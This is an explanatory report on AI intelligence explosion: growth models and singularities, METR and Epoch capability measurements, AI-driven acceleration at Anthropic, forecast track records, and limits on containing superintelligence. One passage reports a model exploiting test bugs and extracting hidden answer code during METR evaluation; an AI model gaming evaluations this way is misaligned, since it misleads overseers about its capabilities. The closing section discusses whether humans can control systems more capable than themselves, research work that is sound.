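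Trials with human teams would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems as the researchers instead, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone achieved nearly as much as doubling both, computing power would be a weak constraint, at least near present levels. Testing whether small-scale discoveries work at the largest scale would be the hardest to arrange, since only a company able to pay for a leading model's training run could do it.

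## How fast growth could become, and whether its course can be known in advance

In the economists' model, algorithmic efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date if r is above 1. Ord traces this result to two simplifications. The model makes the speed of progress depend on a fixed power of A, and it treats improvement as continuous, although AI systems improve in steps that each take time. Without these simplifications, growth can still become extremely fast, but infinity is much harder to reach.

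### When growth reaches infinity

Ord writes the feedback loop in a general form, dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of progress at capability level A. A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ past every finite level:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

A reaches infinity at t* if this integral converges, and stays finite at every date if it diverges. The speed f(A) must also be positive throughout, since growth would stop at any level where f(A) fell to zero. Mathematicians call divergence of the integral the Osgood condition, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) applied it to AI before Ord's paper did.

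The integral of 1/A is log A, which has no upper limit. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also has no upper limit but grows very slowly. But the integral of 1/A² from A₀ upwards never exceeds 1/A₀. The table shows the effect on three quantities that all start at 10 and initially grow at 100% a year, compounded continuously.

| Level | Time if f(A) = A | Time if f(A) = A log₁₀ A | Time if f(A) = A²/10 |
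|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 1 million | 11.5 years | 4.1 years | just under 1 year |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 228 years | 10.6 years | just under 1 year |
| Infinity | never | never | 1 year |

The middle case, Kurzweil's double exponential, grows faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The economists' equation, dA/dt = kA^p, cannot produce it, because growth is exponential when p is 1 and reaches a singularity at any higher value. That singularity can be far off. If p is 1.001, a quantity that starts out growing at 100% a year takes 1,000 years to reach infinity.

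AI research might follow A log A if AI researchers each became slightly more productive as their number grew, for example by learning from one another. Ord admits that this range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that a little duplicated work could push progress out of it. The range is much wider when improvement comes in rounds.

### Rounds and generation time

When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound has to cross the room before it is amplified again. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. The steps in AI research can last months, because developers have to train new models, or years if they need a new kind of chip.

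Suppose the generation time, the length of one round, is always a year, and each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the following years. From the same start, the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at the end of the first year, but growth in rounds never does, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. This also holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

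A's doubling time keeps falling towards zero without causing a singularity, so a falling doubling time alone doesn't show that a singularity is coming. In the fifth round, for example, A grows about 1,800-fold, so it doubles about once a month on average, but the round still lasts a year.

Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Infinitely many rounds take a finite total time.
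2. The total improvement over those rounds is unlimited.

A singularity requires infinite total improvement in a finite total time, and exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Growth is singular because A still increases without limit in a finite total time.

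Whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If both quantities start at 1, the one without a singularity has 620 digits after just over two years. The one with a singularity is still only about 400 after 99 years, then passes every finite level within the next two years.

### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published a model in which the generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. AI takes over the research that keeps doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the argument by Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes. If the first doubling takes two years, the first n doublings take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, so infinitely many take four years.

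Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed does not double in each generation. As Ord reports, it is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, the total is 2(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

If no doubling can take less than three months, Solomonoff's first four doublings are unaffected, because the fourth takes exactly three months and ends at 3.75 years. After that there are four doublings a year, so computer speed grows sixteen-fold annually. At year 4, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The table shows how much the result depends on the minimum doubling time.

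| Shortest possible round | Yearly growth once rounds reach that length | Speed after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2-fold | 16 |
| Six months | 4-fold | 64 |
| Three months | 16-fold | 512 |
| One month | 4,096-fold | about 260,000 |
| No minimum | no steady rate | infinite from year 4 |

Ord thinks some floor is very likely. Researchers may need decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips, and months to improve the main stage of training. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) in seconds. But quick loops like this one change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out if the slower loops stopped.

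Solomonoff's model also leaves out the rising research effort behind Moore's law. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a software version, in which AI systems repeatedly speed up their own training. If such improvement continued indefinitely, it too could reach infinity in a finite time, but nobody expects training time to fall to zero.

### From one exponential to another

If the rounds stop getting shorter but each still multiplies capability by about the same factor, growth becomes exponential again. Ord therefore suggests that an explosion might go through four phases:

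1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again at a much faster, machine-speed rate.
4. Further improvement becomes difficult, and capability levels off at a ceiling.

This is one plausible path among several. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth in the third phase would be linear. A low ceiling could also remove a phase. With Solomonoff's doublings and a three-month minimum per round, a ceiling at a million times the starting speed allows about four years of sixteen-fold annual growth, and a ceiling at a thousand times allows about a year and a half. A ceiling at ten times would end the process before rounds shortened to three months.

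The limits of intelligence itself set the highest possible ceiling on growth. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict every chaotic system. Resources set a lower ceiling, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow.

Limits set by silicon chips, neural networks or training data may be much closer. Gaps in the data could leave a system highly capable in some fields and weak in others. Progress could also stall if the system becomes too large or complex to improve further.

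The economists' power-law equation contains none of these ceilings, so we can't use even an accurate estimate of r to work out where an explosion would end.

### Continuous models with a delay

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that Chan and colleagues treat the date when their model reaches infinity as the point where it breaks down. Ord accepts that a singular curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, could fit much of the growth before it fails. The remaining disagreement is about how soon it fails.

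Li and colleagues took the equation that Chan and colleagues use and added a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. They proved that any delay removes the singularity, however large r is. Growth is still double-exponential, because the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r over each delay period. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A takes as long to grow from a thousand to a million as from a million to a trillion.

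In the example where nine doublings take 17 months, they would take about 27 months if the company upgraded its automated researchers only once every three months, with the same exponents and starting speed. By the same rough calculation, software would be about 25 times as efficient as at the start by month 19, when the continuous equation reaches infinity. The delay makes a large difference early on, but software would still be roughly 300,000 times as efficient after three years, which is hard to believe.

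Growth in Ord's machine-speed phase is much slower than this because he assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. In the delayed model, each round has a larger workforce than the last and achieves a larger multiple. Which assumption is more accurate depends on how much a huge workforce can do in parallel during one round. If most experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, extra researchers add little and Ord's assumption is closer to the truth.

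The proof also assumes that every improvement takes effect only after the full delay. Some improvements, such as faster code for running a model, can take effect almost immediately, and Li and colleagues say their result does not cover a system with an additional instant feedback loop. Such a system would reach a singularity only if the instant loop could keep producing gains by itself, which Ord considers unlikely.

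### Naming the date

Even someone who knew every constant in the equation might not be able to predict when the explosion would come. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, and more often as A rises. In their model, randomness affects when A reaches infinity but not whether an explosion happens, which still depends on r being above 1.

The date when A reaches infinity is much harder to predict if progress comes from a few large breakthroughs rather than many small steps. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, and no delay, improvements of 1% each give a 90% chance that A reaches infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Kurzweil argues on the same basis that many small projects produce a smooth curve.

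As the date approaches, the forecast stays just as imprecise relative to the time left. If each improvement doubles efficiency, there is always a 90% chance that the remaining time is between about 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. A government that needs a year to prepare a response, and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, would have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The 17-month example begins when AI has fully taken over the research, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so in this model the government would have to start before then.

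Early detection is also difficult. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows exactly how fast an explosion would accelerate. The observer must tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which arrive in about 6.6 months and leave about ten months on average. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs to see nine, and less than two months remain on average.

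Real observers see research papers, product releases and incomplete company records. They may also have useful evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much work a company has handed over to AI. Li and colleagues don't present their dates as forecasts, partly because nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement.

### What can be learned from early measurements

A more basic difficulty, according to Ord, is that nobody knows the function f(A). Whether growth is singular depends on the whole function, including its values at levels of capability that no system has reached. Suppose that progress is proportional to A² up to a level of a million, and only to A after that. Every measurement below that level would fit a singularity, but growth would then become exponential and no singularity would occur. Growth that looks exponential today could also become singular later.

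In the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of data. The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but even such a long record did not show that population would keep following it.

Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times for both the main stage of training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

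Small errors matter most near the threshold. The table shows growth under dA/dt = kA^p for three values of p. In each case, A starts at 1, with a growth rate that would double it every year if it stayed constant.

| p | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 29 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.2 | 380 | 37,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 | 8 | 1,024 | 1 million | 540 million |
| 1.05 | 9.0 | 5,000 | 18 billion | no finite value |

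After three years, the highest value is only about 25% above the lowest. Published estimates of software progress differ by much more than that, so researchers could easily miss a gap this small.

Current estimates are close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a central estimate of 1.07 for the returns to efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of its simulations. This happens in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would therefore make the outcome much easier to predict, although the simulations assume that the returns stay constant as AI improves.

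An explosion could also take a long time to arrive, because r may be close to the threshold of 1. Li and colleagues used a range of values for r based on one published estimate. Among the cases with r above 1, the median time to infinity was 17 months, but 15% took more than five years and 7% took more than ten, so a decade without an explosion would not prove that the feedback loop was too weak.

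### Singularities that depend on the measure

Taking the logarithm of a measure can't remove a singularity, but other changes of measure can. Suppose an AI system fails on 10% of its tasks this year, and its failure rate falls by two percentage points a year. Its success rate rises steadily from 90% to 100% in five years, without a singularity. The average number of tasks per failure describes the same improvement, but it has a singularity in the fifth year, when it goes to infinity after rising from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50.

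Ord compares this to a problem in the physics of black holes. An early mathematical description contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to work out that it came from the choice of coordinates. No change of coordinates, however, removes the singularity at the centre.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, is similar to the number of tasks per failure. An infinite horizon would mean a system could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, however long they were. It could still be poor at learning from a few examples or at creative work, and a later system could solve much harder problems with less computing power. So a time horizon heading for infinity wouldn't show that intelligence was too.

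The models of automated research have a related gap. They usually define A as efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord regards this as the least that might happen, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI system good at tasks where a computer can't check the answer. Efficiency could in principle become unlimited while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

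### Danger without a singularity

Ord cautions that research could become dangerously fast even without a singularity or super-exponential growth. A tenfold speed-up, with a decade of progress every year, would be enough.

A company three months behind the leader would then effectively be two and a half years behind, so one company could dominate more easily. If companies kept releasing models at the same intervals, each model would be a much larger advance on the last, and people would have fewer chances to learn from the faults of intermediate systems. Safety research, decisions within companies and society's response would all have to keep up, and AI might not accelerate them as much.

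## What measurements and past forecasts show

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, measurements of new systems should eventually show it. Forecasters rely mostly on METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both help outsiders follow progress, but the most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from inside AI companies, and outsiders can check very little of it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

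Researchers at METR, among them Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), proposed rating AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check each result. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. One way to write the curve is

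P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate. GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

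The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish faster than people. The human times are for people new to the job, who take longer than people who already know the code. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

The table gives the main values. All but the last come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the values for recent models by up to about a fifth.

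| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

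The estimates depend heavily on which tasks are used. The larger set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

### The measurement ceiling

METR warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. People have been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task set "nearly saturated" a month after METR enlarged it.

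Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

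In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

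### Seven months or three

The original study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Whether growth appears to have sped up depends on where the trend line starts and which set of tasks METR uses.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
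| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A later fit charted by Dror Poleg gives similar figures, about 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023. A forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and extends it at each of the three rates for the enlarged set.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the start of 2028 | Reaches a working month (167 hours) | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
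|---|---|---|---|
| 197 days | 80 hours | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| 131 days | 310 hours | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days | 2,200 hours | February 2027 | December 2027 |

At the slowest rate, systems at the start of 2028 would be able to do about two weeks of work, and at the fastest, more than a year's. The slowest and fastest rates put the date when systems can do a working month nearly 18 months apart, and the date for a working year two and a half years apart. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, which is close to the middle row.

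The first new evidence favoured the faster rates. Extrapolating to the end of March 2026 gives about 8 hours at the slowest rate and about 14 at the fastest. METR tested Mythos Preview that month and estimated at least 16 hours, but this was a single estimate at the limit of what METR could measure.

A doubling of the time horizon also may not represent the same improvement at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which probably makes the 89-day figure too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both have time horizons above that range, and the values in the first table imply a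 doubling about every 113 days between them, which is still much faster than every seven months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It uses a statistical model like those that compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

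1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 160 should score 98%. Above 160, scores are too close together to distinguish models well. Epoch estimates all capabilities and difficulties together, so harder benchmarks can replace easier ones as long as some models have taken both.

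Epoch's scale is arbitrary and was set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the leading score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The rise has been steady since then. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives about 166 for September 2026, close to Astra's 167.

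This steadiness seems to be evidence against a feedback loop that was growing stronger. But the index mostly covers released models, and the model most useful for a company's own research may be unreleased.

### Acceleration inside Anthropic

Anthropic rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model does the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how those models rate the work could affect the trend. The share also doesn't measure how fast the research produces better AI. Handing a quarter of the research to a model could bring little gain if other tasks were limiting progress.

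In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

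METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch index about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the estimated share as about 80%. If that is right, progress without the additional help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

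These findings partly reconcile the company's figures with Epoch's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. When the unreleased models are included, the rise looks like an acceleration. But the twofold figure means twice as many points a year, which is twice the progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level.

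Staff who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. These answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack and are probably too high. Even if they were accurate, the gain in overall progress could be much smaller. If labour counts for a third of research and computing power for the rest, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, then 12 times as much labour makes research about 2.3 times as productive (12^(1/3)).

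Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

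A twofold acceleration is large, but it doesn't compress years of progress into months. It also doesn't show whether each point on the index now raises research productivity by the roughly 15% needed for acceleration to sustain itself. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

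### Real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

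Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show forecasters have badly overestimated AI. His point about the level of capability is strong. METR's tests gave the best models a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring, yet OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Some of this gap is expected because OpenAI's staff know their own code, while METR's testers start without that knowledge.

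Agents' performance on real work seems to lag well behind their benchmark results, but it isn't clear that it is improving much more slowly. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling about every five months. A fit to two points is very rough, and staff may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate between June and October.

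Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a harder test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers from published work. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

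Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had already settled on their own approach to each question. But the result agrees with METR's finding that models can't yet design useful tests. In both cases the agents could do the technical work but struggled to decide what was worth doing or to recognise a good answer. Sceptics such as Narayanan expected this weakness. It limits how much research a company can hand over to agents today, but these results don't show how long it will last.

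### Forecasts against outcomes

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it gave numbers and dates. It described AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Early results suggested that this timeline was too fast. When GPT-5 came out that August, a forum user called tdko compared its 80% horizon of 25 minutes with a curve from the scenario that reached four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 also scored about 75% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of the month. When the project graded its own 2025 predictions, it estimated that progress on the numerical measures was very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and it found most of its qualitative predictions on schedule.

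By November 2026, *AI 2027* looked too slow on its most important measure, how much AI speeds up research. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate of a twofold speedup as several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. The scenario overestimated benchmark scores but may have underestimated the effect on research, and a single grade for the whole forecast would hide this difference.

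Other trend forecasts have been too cautious. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, studied tasks that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that the time horizon for these tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A few months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The exact value is uncertain because Astra was close to the top of what the test could measure, but it had almost certainly passed 7 minutes more than a year earlier than forecast.

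Sceptics' short-term claims have also held up poorly. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the time of GPT-5's release, Ege Erdil said AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on its own. Within a year, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. He also said that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder, and nothing has yet contradicted that. Most researchers in the article thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. METR later found that Anthropic had completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

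Panels of forecasters have not done better. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 and 2047 dates are less clearly wrong, because the institute's definition of artificial general intelligence requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

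In late 2024, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus put the first general AI system at about 2031. By July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032, even though scores on many benchmarks had risen faster than people expected. These two trends can be consistent, because the question also requires a system to assemble a model car, so slow progress in robotics can delay the date however good AI becomes at mathematics or programming.

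Such dates can also change quickly. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project and others moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. He complains that forecasters should not have needed METR's confirmation to change their minds, because the companies had been describing this acceleration for months.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

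They disagreed more about the route. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while those at universities more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss an intelligence explosion. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

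Company researchers and academics both have reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and companies that depend on investors gain from exaggerating. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. But company researchers have access to better evidence, and they seem to have been more accurate about the speed of progress over the following year.

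Participants in 15 of the interviews distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and they often expected choosing to be harder for AI. The tests by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues fit that expectation. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do research, half thought companies would keep it for themselves and only a fifth expected a public release. The prediction that companies would keep it looks prescient now that unreleased models are doing some of Anthropic's research.

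We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, about six in seven of whom did not take part, and they found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Only seven participants worked at a leading AI company at the time.

### Early notice

Over one or two years, broad measures of capability have been the easiest to predict. The leading score on Epoch's index has stayed close to a straight line since 2024. One could also have predicted that METR's time horizon would rise, but not by how much. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 at the published seven-month doubling time gives about two and a half hours for that November, but METR measured more than five.

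Forecasters have done worse at predicting when AI would pass a particular milestone, how much benchmark gains would help with real work, and how much AI would speed up research. The research speedup is the most closely related to an intelligence explosion, and outsiders have only one independent estimate of it, for one company.

Some published figures will soon stop being useful as warnings. Claude already writes so much of Anthropic's code that its share has little room left to rise. Spending on agents can keep rising without better results. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 in October, up 62% in a month. That figure measures how much work people delegate, but not how much of it succeeds.

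Scores for public models would probably show an acceleration late, since companies can use a new model in their research months before they release it. The rate at which Anthropic's models gain points, including unreleased ones, would show it sooner if METR or the company updated that rate every few months. OpenAI's success rates by length and type of task could show which parts of research still slow the rest. The best early sign may be the share of AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful. It was zero in November 2026, and a sustained rise would suggest that AI was starting to take over the choices that people still make.

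## Whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves

Measurements may show that AI research is speeding up, but not whether people could control the systems it produces. Some computer scientists argue that nobody could control a superintelligence, even in principle. Most experiments measure only how often a weaker overseer, human or machine, can catch what a stronger system does wrong.

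### The halting-problem proof

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, use it to argue that perfect containment is impossible. By containment they mean a strategy that blocks a system whenever its actions would harm people and lets it run otherwise. This requires a checker that always gives the right answer. Their proof goes as follows:

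1. Suppose there is a checker that can tell whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
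5. Turing proved that no program can work this out for every T, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, including the one in step 2. They conclude that no algorithm could decide in every case whether to let it act. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no general test could even establish whether a program is superintelligent.

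The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. The program in step 2 could be quite simple, so the proof also rules out a perfect checker for phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that those programs won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle that question.

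### Building only what people can check

The proof concerns a checker that must be right about every program. Developers could use a more limited checker, because they can refuse to run any program it can't verify, even if many of those programs are harmless. For example, a checker that approved only programs without loops or other repetition would reject most useful software, but it would never approve a program that ran forever. Engineers already use mathematical methods to verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains.

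Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. To help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, they argue, it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and information about the state of the world. This may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish which systems would be useful. Developers might still get a great deal of value from a system restricted enough to check.

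Building only checkable systems is much harder if the systems learn. A neural network does a fixed amount of calculation to produce each word, so the halting problem doesn't arise at that level, though it can arise when the network writes and runs its own programs. The larger difficulty is that developers would have to define "harm" precisely enough to check for it and find some checkable structure in the billions of numbers produced by training. The result would also have to hold in new situations and after further training. In practice, developers test their models instead of proving them safe, so they must assume that behaviour in tests is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere.

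### Yampolskiy's wider case

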